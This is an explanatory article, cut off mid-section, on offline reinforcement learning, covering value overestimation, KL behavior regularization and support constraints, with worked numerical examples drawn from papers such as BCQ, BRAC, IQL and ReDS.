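# Behavior regularization and support constraints: keeping planners near their data, and what this costs in new plans

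## Why a planner is kept close to its data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward. The program usually learns by trial and error, acting, observing what happens and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns instead from a fixed dataset of past behavior, produced by people or other programs, and nobody tests what it has learned until training is over. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that trials are expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine, and that large records of past behavior might replace them.

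Most algorithms in this field penalize the program for departing from the recorded behavior, as Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, which argues for an alternative. The penalty is slightly odd, since the point of optimizing is to do better than the recorded behavior. It is used because of a statistical effect that appears whenever someone picks the best of many uncertain estimates.

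### The basic terms

Hopper is a standard test problem in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. The *action* a is what the program does next, here the force it applies at each joint. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a *reward* r, which in Hopper depends mostly on forward speed. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions.

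The program tries to maximize the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A *value function* Q(s,a) gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the program had the exact Q of the best policy, it could plan by simply taking the action with the highest Q in every state. In practice it has only an estimate of Q, usually a neural network fitted to data. Some programs also fit a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and use it to simulate the future. Here, "planner" means either a search through simulated futures or a policy that maximizes a learned Q.

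The *dataset* is a list of recorded steps (s, a, r, s′), and the *behavior policy* β is the policy that produced them. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) defines β as the distribution of actions in the dataset for each state, a definition that still applies when several people or programs collected the data. The *support* of β is the set of actions it takes with positive probability. In practice, the probability must exceed a small threshold, because a finite dataset will rarely contain an action that β takes once in a million times.

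The *KL divergence* measures how far π has moved from β. In a given state it is

KL(π||β) = Σ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s) / β(a|s)],

where the sum runs over actions and the unit is the nat. Suppose β takes one action 90% of the time and another 10%. A policy that always takes the common action has a divergence of 0.11 nats, and one that always takes the rare action has 2.3. For a policy that takes an action β never takes, the divergence is infinite.

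### The highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a planner can choose among 100 actions that are missing from its data, each with a true value of 10. Its estimate for each action is 10 plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 2. Each estimate is unbiased, but the planner picks the action with the highest estimate. Since the true values are all equal, that is the action with the highest noise, and its estimate is almost certainly too high.

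The size of the effect follows from the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1)dx, where φ is the density and Φ the cumulative probability. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws, which by symmetry is twice the expected maximum. For 100 draws the distance is 5.015, so the highest draw is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The planner therefore predicts about 15 from its chosen action and gets 10.

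So far the only harm is a wrong forecast, because all the actions are equally good. But if we add one action that the data covers well, with a true value of 14 and an accurate estimate, the planner will choose an untried action instead whenever the noise in any untried action's estimate is above two standard deviations. This happens with probability 1 − Φ(2)^n.

| Untried actions, each truly worth 10 | Average estimate of the best-looking one | Chance that the planner passes over the known action worth 14 |
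|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.7 | 7% |
| 10 | 13.1 | 21% |
| 100 | 15.0 | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 16.5 | nearly 100% |

Adding options makes the planner worse off, even though the added options are no worse than the others. A better search procedure does not help, because it finds the highest estimate more reliably.

Decision analysts call the forecasting half of this the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The paper's example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives of equal value and an expected disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations. The disappointment shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because noise then changes the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the paper (2007) replaces some faulty simulation figures and shows the same pattern.

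The independence and the normal distribution are conveniences too. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove a version without either. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors of their estimates sum to zero with a mean square of C > 0, then the highest estimate exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m−1)). This minimum shrinks as m grows, but they describe that as an artifact of the worst-case construction; in their simulation with independent normal errors the bias rose with the number of actions. They also cite a 1993 result by Thrun and Schwartz for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, which implies an average excess of ε(m−1)/(m+1). With 100 actions that is already 0.98ε, and further options add almost nothing. So a great deal depends on how large the worst errors can get. (In Hopper the actions form a continuum, which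 is less alarming than it sounds, because neighboring actions tend to share their errors and so do not count as separate draws.)

### Errors that no trial corrects

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for unrealistic value estimates of state-action pairs that are missing from the dataset. The paper traces the error to several related causes. The simplest is missing data, where the estimate can be arbitrarily bad. In a random environment, a few recorded outcomes may also give a poor estimate of how likely each outcome is. And because training weights each state-action pair by its frequency in the dataset, the network may fit poorly on the pairs the new policy visits most.

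A small example shows how flawless data can still lead to a wrong result. There are two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in state 0. The dataset holds only the two steps of the optimal cycle, action 1 in state 0 and then action 0 in state 1. An older method, kernel-based reinforcement learning, estimates an action's value by averaging over recorded uses of the same action in similar states. Each action has only one recorded use, so the method assigns its value to both states. With γ = 0.99, action 1 gets about 50.3 in both states and action 0 about 49.7. These estimates are correct for the recorded steps, but the resulting policy also takes action 1 in state 1, where it earns nothing, and keeps taking it.

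A program that learns by trial can correct its estimate of an overrated action by taking the action, receiving a poor reward and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful for such a program, since they lead it to places it has not explored. A program that learns from a fixed dataset cannot make this correction because it cannot try the action.

### How one wrong value spreads

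Most value-based methods also use their own estimates as training targets, a practice called *bootstrapping*. In Q-learning, the classic method, the program takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and moves Q(s,a) toward

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′),

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state. The step itself really happened. But the maximum includes actions that nobody took in s′, and the selection effect operates on those.

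Suppose that γ = 0.99 and the highest estimate in s′ is 100 too high. The target for the recorded action that leads to s′ is then 99 too high. If this makes that action look like the best one in its own state, the error passes to the state before. If the same thing happens at each earlier state, the error is still about 90 after ten steps and 37 after a hundred, even if the dataset covers all of these states thoroughly. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same backward movement from a state to its predecessors.

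Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write this as a recursion in which the error after one round of training is at most the new error of that round plus γ times the largest expected error from the round before. If each round adds a new error of at most δ, the bound adds up to δ/(1−γ), or 100δ when γ = 0.99. This assumes δ stays constant. But training never directly reduces the error at actions missing from the data, so higher values at recorded actions can raise the extrapolated values, which then raise the targets again, and the estimates can grow without limit.

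Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that raising every value estimate by the same amount would not change the ranking of actions, and so would not harm the policy. In practice, they add, the errors are uneven, so bootstrapping spreads false information about which states are better than others. Their remedy, Double Q-learning, chooses an action with one set of estimates and evaluates it with another, so that the chance error behind the choice does not also inflate the action's value. This helps considerably when the errors come from noise, but much less when they come from missing data, because a second network fitted to the same records adds no evidence about untried actions.

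### The 2019 experiments on fixed data

Researchers had long called Q-learning and its relatives "off-policy", meaning that in principle they can learn from data produced by any policy. In a 2019 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this held for the deep-learning versions. They used DDPG, a then-standard algorithm in which one network estimates Q and a second learns to output actions with high estimated Q. In each test, one DDPG agent acted in Hopper and generated the data. A second DDPG agent, initialized separately at random, trained on that data without ever acting. They repeated everything over five random seeds and, every 5,000 steps, ran the learned policy in the simulator for ten episodes to measure its actual reward.

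There were three datasets:

- *Final buffer.* The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions (scale 0.5). The second agent then learned from the complete, varied record.
- *Concurrent.* Both agents trained side by side for a million steps on the same growing record, with milder noise (scale 0.1), but only the first one acted.
- *Imitation.* The researchers trained DDPG with 15 seeds, kept the five best agents as experts, and had them record a million steps of expert behavior.

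The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. Fujimoto and colleagues published the results as learning curves, so there is no single figure for the gap, but in the concurrent test it appeared in every trial. That test leaves the fewest other explanations, because both agents used the same algorithm, the same data and the same amount of training. The main difference was that the first agent's own actions had generated the data, so the data included its mistakes but not the second agent's. In the imitation test, the learner soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. Expert data is a poor guide for a maximizer in one respect, because it shows what good actions earn but contains hardly any record of the results of bad ones. Simply copying the expert worked well on the same data.

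Others soon found the same thing. Kumar and colleagues trained SAC, another standard algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. SAC's actual returns were negative, while its estimated values were hugely positive. Enlarging the dataset did not fix this, which counts against ordinary overfitting as the explanation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the test to Atari games, where the player chooses from a short list of actions. Standard algorithms again scored below the policy that had produced their data.

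DDPG does not always fail this way. Fujimoto and colleagues also trained it on 5,000 steps of purely random behavior on two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, and it learned both. Those problems are small enough for random actions to cover nearly everything that matters. The failure comes from combining maximization with gaps in the data.

These algorithms are old, but the effect also occurs in newer ones. When Ni and colleagues removed the usual penalties from a modern method, the versions that simulated only a few steps ahead failed because of severe overestimation. Simulating 64 to 512 steps ahead controlled the overestimation, because more of the target then comes from predicted rewards and less from the bootstrapped value. Staying near the data is the most common of several remedies.

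### Errors and discoveries

There are three main remedies. The first subtracts a penalty, often a KL divergence, that grows as π moves away from β. The second forbids actions outside the support of β and lets the planner choose freely among the rest. The third trains a generative model on recorded trajectories so that it can produce new ones resembling them, and draws plans from that model.

Each of these uses the recorded data to decide which actions are acceptable. A high estimate for an untried action may be an error that the maximization has picked out, or the action may really be better. The data alone can't always show which, and a bound that can't distinguish the two cases forbids both. This is a serious drawback because offline reinforcement learning aims for the highest reward, and *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) points out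 that achieving it may require leaving the recorded behavior.

It would be better to detect the errors directly. Fujimoto and colleagues tried a version of this in the imitation test. They trained ensembles of four and ten value networks, and trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still chose actions unlike the expert's and performed poorly. Even a perfect measure of uncertainty would show only which actions have unknown values, not what those values are.

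Ni and colleagues isolate the problem in a small example with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the dataset contains only plays on that machine. An ensemble of reward models fitted to this data disagrees about ten times as much on the second machine as on the first. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the program plays the first machine forever, whatever the second one pays. If the second pays 20% of the time, the penalty prevents a loss of 0.3 per play, and if it pays 80%, the penalty costs 0.3 per play. A program without the penalty, trained to experiment briefly and then settle, did slightly worse when the second machine was the worse one and clearly better when it was the better one. But it had 100 plays in which to find out which was better. A planner can't experiment this way if it must commit to an untried action at once and has no easy way to test it.

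## Penalizing divergence from the behavior policy

The mildest of these bounds leaves every recorded action open to the planner, but charges it for changing how often it takes each one. In a given state, the planner looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[Q(a)] − α KL(π||β),

where E is the average over the actions that π takes. The weight α sets the price of one nat of divergence in units of reward. At α = 0 there is no charge and the planner takes the highest estimate, while a very large α keeps π almost equal to β. Since nobody knows β exactly, most programs measure the distance from a *reference policy* instead, usually a network trained to imitate the recorded behavior. (Some game-playing programs use the same penalty to keep their search close to human play.)

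### The exact solution

Define

π*(a) = β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, with Z = Σ β(a) · exp(Q(a)/α).

Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. To see that π* is the best policy, solve the definition for Q, which gives Q(a) = α ln Z + α ln[π*(a)/β(a)], and put this into the objective. The terms in β cancel, leaving

α ln Z − α KL(π||π*).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the score reaches its maximum, α ln Z, at π = π*.

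The planner therefore starts from the recorded probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. An action with zero probability under β keeps zero probability, however high its estimate. Adding the same amount to every Q doesn't change the resulting policy, because dividing by Z cancels it. But multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so a value of α that works in one task may be far too weak in another.

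### A rare action with a high estimate

Suppose β takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and their estimated values are 1, 2 and 10. The last two columns of the table show the policy's true average return if the third action is worth 10, as estimated, and if it is worth 0.

| α | Probability of the third action | Divergence in nats | Return if it is worth 10 | Return if it is worth 0 |
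|---|---|---|---|---|
| β itself | 0.1% | 0 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 7.0% | 0.26 | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 84% | 5.4 | 8.67 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 6.9 | 10.0 | 0.00 |

At α = 2, the planner still does about as well as the people who recorded the data if the 10 is an error, but it gets very little of the available gain if the 10 is real. At α = 1, it gets most of the gain if the 10 is real but has almost no protection if the 10 is an error. The change is abrupt because exp(10/α) rises from 148 to about 22,000 as α falls from 2 to 1.

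No choice of α gives the better outcome in both columns, because β and the estimated Q are the same in both.

### The penalty as a lowered value

The KL divergence is itself an average over the actions of π, so the objective equals the average of

Q(a) − α ln[π(a)/β(a)].

A KL penalty is equivalent to lowering each action's value by α times the log of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under β. In the example with α = 1, the third action's probability rises from 0.1% to 84%, which lowers its value by 6.74, from 10 to 3.26. The planner takes the other two actions less often than β did, so their values rise by 2.26 and 1.26, also to 3.26. All three adjusted values equal α ln Z, so the planner gains nothing by shifting more probability between actions.

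This adjustment depends on π, but only through a bonus for acting randomly. Apart from that bonus, the penalty lowers each Q by the fixed amount α ln[1/β(a)], which is 6.9α for the third action. Making an action ten times rarer would reduce its Q by only another 2.3α. The penalty therefore grows slowly with rarity, while a model's errors may grow faster. An error of 100 in an estimate outweighs the penalty at any ordinary α.

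### Planning against the worst reward

The lowered values also have an interpretation as a game. Imagine an opponent who sees the planner's policy and then changes the rewards to hurt it, within certain limits. Husain and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, connected a general class of convex penalties to changed rewards of this kind. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the limits for particular penalties. If Δ(a) is the amount that the opponent takes off the reward of action a, the KL penalty corresponds in each state to the limit

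Σ β(a) · exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1.

The opponent's most harmful choice is Δ(a) = α ln[π(a)/β(a)], which equals the reduction above. Maximizing the penalized objective is therefore the same as maximizing the return under the worst permitted change of reward. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman and colleagues (2021) started from uncertain rewards and showed that planning against them, when transitions are known, amounts to planning with a penalty on the policy.

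A smaller α limits the opponent to smaller changes in reward. In a small grid world with a prize worth 5 and a reward of −1 for each step in water, Brekelmans and colleagues found that strongly penalized policies withstood larger changes in reward but had a lower penalized return. With a weak penalty, the agent behaved almost as if there were no opponent.

The penalty protects exactly against the errors that satisfy the limit, and these never include an isolated overestimate, the error that most worries the designer of an offline planner. With no changes at all, the sum already equals 1, so the opponent must balance every reduction with an increase elsewhere in the same state. A single overestimate, with all other estimates correct, has no such compensation. Suppose again that the third action is really worth 0. Then Δ = (0, 0, 10), and at α = 1 the sum is about 23, far outside the limit.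 The theorem promises a return of at least 3.26 for the rewards it covers, but here the policy earns 0.24.

### Charging for the future, or only for the present

When a task takes many steps, the penalty can go in two places. Wu and colleagues compared them in 2019 in a common framework, *behavior regularized actor critic* (BRAC). An actor-critic program alternates between fitting Q, the critic, and improving the policy, the actor.

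The first option is a *value penalty*. The program subtracts the divergence when it computes the targets for Q as well as when it updates the policy. The target for a recorded step becomes

r + γ · {Q(s′,a′) − α ln[π(a′|s′)/β(a′|s′)]},

with a′ drawn from π. An action now loses value if it leads to states in which π will depart from the data later on. If π departs by 0.5 nats in every state, with α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total charge along the future is 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The second option, *policy regularization*, leaves the targets alone and charges only for the divergence in the current state, here 0.5.

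Wu and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots, including Hopper. For each robot, they trained a policy part of the way, added different kinds of noise, and recorded five datasets of a million steps each. Both versions beat the partly trained policy, while plain imitation never did. The value penalty usually scored slightly higher but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

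Choosing those settings was a bigger concern. The researchers tried five penalty strengths and six learning rates for each method, then picked the best combination by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset can't do. They also tested whether the learned Q-values could guide the choice instead, but high values did not reliably go with good performance, even when training had not diverged. This is a serious gap because, in the three-action example, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether α is 1 or 2.

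One response is to fix the permitted divergence and let the program adjust α during training. Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, favor this because one cannot tell from a fixed α how far the policy will move. Wu and colleagues had found that a fixed α worked slightly but consistently better. In their tests of an adaptive method, the policy almost never stayed within the limit, so α kept rising. The disagreement has persisted in later work.

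### What each direction of the divergence punishes

KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty so far is KL(π||β), which averages over the learned policy's actions. One could also use KL(β||π), which averages over the recorded actions.

With the same β, if π puts half of its probability on the third action and keeps the other two in proportion, KL(π||β) is 2.8 nats and KL(β||π) is 0.7. If the third action had probability one in a million under β, KL(π||β) would be 6.2 and KL(β||π) would still be 0.7. KL(β||π) therefore penalizes a shift toward a nearly unrecorded action only weakly, but it strongly penalizes dropping an action that is common in the data. If π instead never takes the second action and keeps the other two in proportion, KL(β||π) is infinite, while KL(π||β) is only about 0.36.

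For a planner that should avoid unfamiliar actions and remain free to drop bad ones, KL(π||β) is the natural choice. A limit on it also limits the probability that π can give to a rare event. (The names are a trap. Brekelmans and colleagues call this direction "forward", and other researchers call the same direction "reverse".)

Imitation uses the other direction of the KL divergence. It trains a network to maximize the probability of the recorded actions, which is equivalent to minimizing KL(β||π). This works poorly when the network can represent only one peak. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A single bell curve fitted to their steering is centered between the two groups, where the action is to drive straight at the obstacle.

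Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example. About 30% of the recorded actions cluster around −2 and 70% around 2, and the learned policy is a narrow bell curve. KL(β||π) is smallest when the curve is centered at the overall average, 0.8, and KL(π||β) is smallest when it is centered on the larger peak. Zhang and colleagues mainly criticize a third measure, *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar samples from the two policies are to each other with how similar samples from each policy are among themselves. Minimizing MMD puts the curve near 0, where almost no actions were recorded.

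The same problem appeared in training. Zhang and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, some of which mix data from a mediocre policy with data from an expert. On two of these mixed datasets, for HalfCheetah and the walking robot Walker2d, BRAC+ with MMD failed to beat plain imitation, while BRAC+ with KL(π||β) did far better. Wu and colleagues had found no consistent difference between MMD, KL and other measures, but their datasets mostly came from one partly trained policy plus noise, so the behavior policy probably had few separate peaks.

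Using the right direction does not help if the reference policy is itself a bell curve fitted by imitation. The curve's center lies in the gap, so the penalty pulls π there too. In BRAC+, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a more flexible generative network as the reference. They also replaced noisy estimates of the divergence with an upper bound that can be computed directly. On a Hopper dataset with mixed mediocre and expert behavior, the two original BRAC versions scored 1.9 and 0.8, while simple imitation scored 111.9. BRAC+ scored 111.2, about the same as imitation and no better than the recorded expert.

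### Small divergence, exploding values

Zhang and colleagues also showed that Q-values can grow without limit while the KL divergence stays small. A KL limit restricts the probabilities in π, but an action with a small probability can still contribute a large error if its Q-value is wrong by an enormous amount. Bootstrapping can then amplify that error from one round to the next. Their proof assumes that the network generalizes so that values keep rising enough at the recorded actions and the current policy always has room to increase its estimated value. In their ablation tests, Q-values did diverge on three of the six datasets.

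Their remedy limits how steeply Q may rise as the action changes, with a stronger limit when π is further from the data. This stabilized the values and usually improved the results. In one Hopper test with MMD, the results got worse because the network had extrapolated correctly and the extra penalty suppressed that extrapolation.

Another weakness of a penalty applied state by state is that it ignores how rarely the dataset visits a state. If a dataset contains a few expert trajectories and a large amount of poor behavior, the policy learns to imitate the expert in states that only the expert reached. It has little data there, so small mistakes compound, and it might have done better by combining good parts of the poor but plentiful behavior.

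### Policies with many peaks

Unlike a single bell curve, a diffusion policy can represent several separate clusters of actions. It starts with random noise and turns it into an action through a series of small denoising steps. However, the probability of the final action is hard to calculate, so the KL penalty is too.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a *pathwise* KL divergence. They first train a diffusion model on the recorded actions as the reference and start the learned policy from a copy of it. At each denoising step n, both models produce a bell curve of the same width σ, with means μ_π and μ_β. The divergence between the two curves is

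‖μ_π − μ_β‖² / (2σ²),

and the program adds this up over all the steps.

This sum measures the distance between whole denoising paths, so it could penalize a policy for reaching a familiar action by an unusual path. The paper proves that the best policy is still β exp(Q/α), the same as under the ordinary penalty. This is because the path divergence is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, and the two are equal if the policy reaches each action by the same paths as the reference. On two-dimensional test data, the trained policy closely matched samples drawn directly from this formula, including their separate clusters.

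The program, BDPO, averaged about 95 on nine D4RL movement datasets. An earlier diffusion method, DAC, averaged 93, and CQL, a widely used 2020 method that directly lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions, averaged 78. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, BDPO averaged 84 and CQL 51. The other methods' scores come from their own papers, so small differences mean little. A more controlled test replaced the diffusion policy with a bell curve or a single fixed action and retuned the penalty each time. The simpler policies learned faster but generally reached lower final scores.

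The penalty's weight is still hard to choose. Gao and colleagues found that weakening the penalty generally improved scores, but on one Walker2d dataset performance fell when the penalty became too weak. They kept the weight α fixed because adjusting it automatically made the penalty fluctuate. In addition to the KL penalty, BDPO trains ten value networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the average target. Making this second penalty too large or too small also hurt the results.

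### Training inside a learned world model

The same penalty can restrain a policy that practices in a simulated world. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learns Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without practicing in the game itself. Its goal is to obtain a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

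The agent first learns a world model that predicts the next video frames from the player's actions. It then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as chopping wood or mining iron. Finally, it generates imagined play inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, and improves its policy by reinforcement learning on the predicted rewards. The training loss includes KL(π||reference) with a weight of 0.3, where the reference is a frozen copy of the imitating policy. Hafner and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence to keep the policy within "the space of reasonable behaviors". The penalty appears only in the policy's loss, not in the value network's targets, so this is policy regularization in BRAC's terms.

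The formula β exp(Q/α) does not carry over directly to Dreamer 4, because its policy update uses only whether an imagined action turned out better or worse than the value network predicted, not by how much. An action that looks better by 10 gets no more weight than one that looks better by 1, which probably limits the effect of large errors even without the divergence penalty.

The researchers tested the agent over 1,000 hour-long games, before and after the imagined practice. The share of games in which it made an iron pickaxe rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the average time to make one fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. It found a diamond in none of the games before the practice and in 0.7% of them after. It did not improve at easy steps such as collecting wood, at which the imitating policy already succeeded more than 99% of the time.

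These gains show that a planner penalized for diverging from its reference policy can still improve on it. The paper reports no run without the penalty, so how much the penalty contributed is unclear. The reference policy was also better than an average sample of the recorded play, because its imitation training used only stretches in which a player accomplished one of the 20 tasks, which included mining a diamond.

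## Restricting choice to actions the data contains

A KL penalty charges a planner for every change in frequency, even a change between two actions that the data covers well. If drivers merge onto a highway smoothly 5% of the time, a planner that always merges smoothly pays ln 20, or about 3 nats, although the records may show clearly how smooth merges turn out. A *support constraint* drops this charge. Its only rule is

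if β(a|s) = 0, then π(a|s) = 0,

and the planner may choose among the remaining actions in any proportion.

In practice, programs ban actions with β(a|s) below a small threshold ε. Consider again the three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001 and estimated values 1, 2 and 10. With a threshold of 1%, the planner always takes the second action and gets a return of 2, whether the 10 is real or an error. If it is an error, no KL penalty does nearly as well. The best return over all values of α is about 1.35, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the third action also keeps the planner close to the first. But with a threshold of 0.01%, the planner always takes the third action and gets either 10 or 0. The planner can take any allowed action every time, even if that action is rare in the data.

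### How programs impose the constraint

The 2018 paper by Fujimoto and colleagues that introduced extrapolation error also proposed an early remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ). A generative network learns to produce actions like the recorded ones. In each state, the program samples a few candidates from this network (ten in the original experiments), lets a second network adjust each one slightly, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It computes its training targets the same way, so it maximizes only over plausible actions.

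BCQ has no explicit threshold for these continuous actions, but the number of candidates, n, has a similar effect. An action with probability p appears among the candidates with probability 1 − (1−p)^n, which stays small until n approaches 1/p. The table applies this formula to the three actions, assuming a perfect generative network and no adjustments.

| Bound | Probability of the third action | Return if it is worth 10 | Return if it is worth 0 |
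|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = 2 | 7.0% | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| Threshold of 1% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best of 10 candidates | 1.0% | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| Best of 100 candidates | 9.5% | 2.76 | 1.81 |
| Best of 1,000 candidates | 63% | 7.06 | 0.74 |
| Threshold of 0.01% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

A more thorough search therefore weakens the constraint. For Atari games, where the program can list every action, the 2019 benchmarking paper used a version of BCQ that allowed only actions at least 30% as probable as the most common one.

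*Supported policy optimization* (SPOT) penalizes rare actions instead of banning them. It estimates the density β of the recorded actions and maximizes Q(a) + α ln β(a). This is the KL penalty without its bonus for acting randomly, and it still favors common actions over less common ones that the data also covers. In the example, the planner takes the third action when α is below about 1.37 and the first when α is higher. It never takes the second, which a 1% threshold would select.

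Other methods evaluate only actions that occur in the dataset. In *implicit Q-learning* (IQL), Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) replace the maximum in the training target with an upper *expectile* of the recorded actions' values. This is a kind of average in which values above the result count more than values below it, nine times as much at a setting of 0.9. For the three actions, that setting gives 1.8, compared with a plain average of 1.3 and a maximum of 10. The program thus learns roughly the value of the better recorded actions without evaluating any unrecorded ones. Its final policy comes from imitation, with more weight on actions that did better than average. This again gives a policy of the form β exp(Q/α), which still depends on how common each action was in the data.

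*In-sample actor-critic* (InAC) removes that dependence. Under a KL penalty, the value of a state is α ln Σ β(a) exp(Q(a)/α). InAC drops β and sums exp(Q(a)/α) over the supported actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one with the same value. The dataset contains few samples of rare actions, so InAC has to divide by an estimate of β to restore their weight. If it estimates a probability of 0.1% as 0.2%, the action gets half the weight it should.

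*Policy Constraint By Only Support Constraint For Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that existing constraints are too conservative to let a policy π improve much on the recorded policy β. Its training term rewards the total probability that π places inside the support of β. A policy that always takes one rare but supported action maximizes this term, so in principle the term does not favor common actions.

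### Finding the edge of the data

All of this requires knowing which actions are in the support. With a short list of actions and many visits to each state, the program can count how often each action was taken. Robots and cars have continuous states and actions, so hardly any exact combination occurs twice. Hopper has 11 numbers in its state and 3 in its action. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10^14 cells, and a dataset of a million steps fills at most one in a hundred million of them. Almost every action a planner might take is therefore literally missing from the data, and the program needs a model to estimate which unrecorded actions are close enough to the recorded ones.

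The models are usually networks that estimate a density, which makes the threshold harder to interpret than one on a probability. If forces range from −1 to 1 and the recorded forces are spread evenly, the density is 0.5 for a single joint, 0.125 for Hopper's three joints and 0.016 for HalfCheetah's six. The data covers the whole range in each case, but a threshold of 0.1 would admit every action in Hopper and none in HalfCheetah. A bell curve also has a positive density everywhere, so without a threshold the constraint would forbid nothing.

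A density model that smooths too much will blend the drivers who pass an obstacle on the left with those who pass it on the right. It will then assign a high density to driving straight at the obstacle, and a support constraint based on it will permit this. A model that smooths too little rejects harmless actions between recorded ones. Such errors matter more than their average size suggests because the planner searches for the permitted action with the highest Q, and Q is least reliable where the density model has wrongly extended the support.

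### Rooms and hallways

Support constraints are most useful when people act alike in some situations and differently in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto highways in many different ways, some of them dangerous. In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call such data *heteroskedastic*, a statistical term meaning that variability differs from one situation to another. A distribution constraint uses the same weight α in every state, so it can be too strict for the merge and too lax for the red light.

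One test of this uses a maze on a grid of 24 by 16 cells, in which wide rooms alternate with narrow hallways. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, must not hit the walls, and gets a reward of 1 only at the goal. The recorded behavior in the hallways always leads toward the goal. In the rooms it is varied and heads away from the exit 80% of the time. To solve the maze, a planner has to follow the data closely in the hallways and depart from it sharply in the rooms.

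A rough calculation shows why it is hard to choose one α for both the rooms and the hallway. Suppose the exit action has a probability of 5% in the rooms, and a network that blurs neighboring cells gives a crash in the hallway a probability of 0.1%. Under the formula β exp(Q/α), the exit action becomes ten times as likely as the wrong direction only if α is below g/5.1, where g is the difference between their values. The chance of a crash stays around 1% or less only if α is above e/2.3, where e is the amount by which the crash's estimated value exceeds that of the safe step. Both conditions can hold only if e is less than about 0.45g. With a single reward at the end and γ = 0.99, a step toward the goal is worth only 2% more than a step away from it, so no α works if the crash's estimated value is 1% higher than the safe step's. A threshold of 1% on β would permit the exit action and forbid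 the crash, however large e is.

Singh and colleagues tried two distribution-constraint methods, CQL and *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR), over a range of strengths. AWR imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did well. The researchers tuned both methods by their actual performance in the maze, but neither reached the goal at any strength they tried. With a strong constraint the agent copied the aimless behavior in the rooms, and with a weak one it hit the walls in the hallways more often.

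Their own method, ReDS, modifies CQL. In its simplest form, one round of CQL lowers the value of each action by

α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1].

This is negative for an action that the planner takes less often than the data did, so CQL raises the value of common actions even when they are bad. ReDS trains an additional network ρ to imitate the *worst* of the recorded actions, and lowers the values of actions drawn half from π and half from ρ. The reduction becomes

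α[π(a|s) + ρ(a|s) − 2β(a|s)] / (2β(a|s)).

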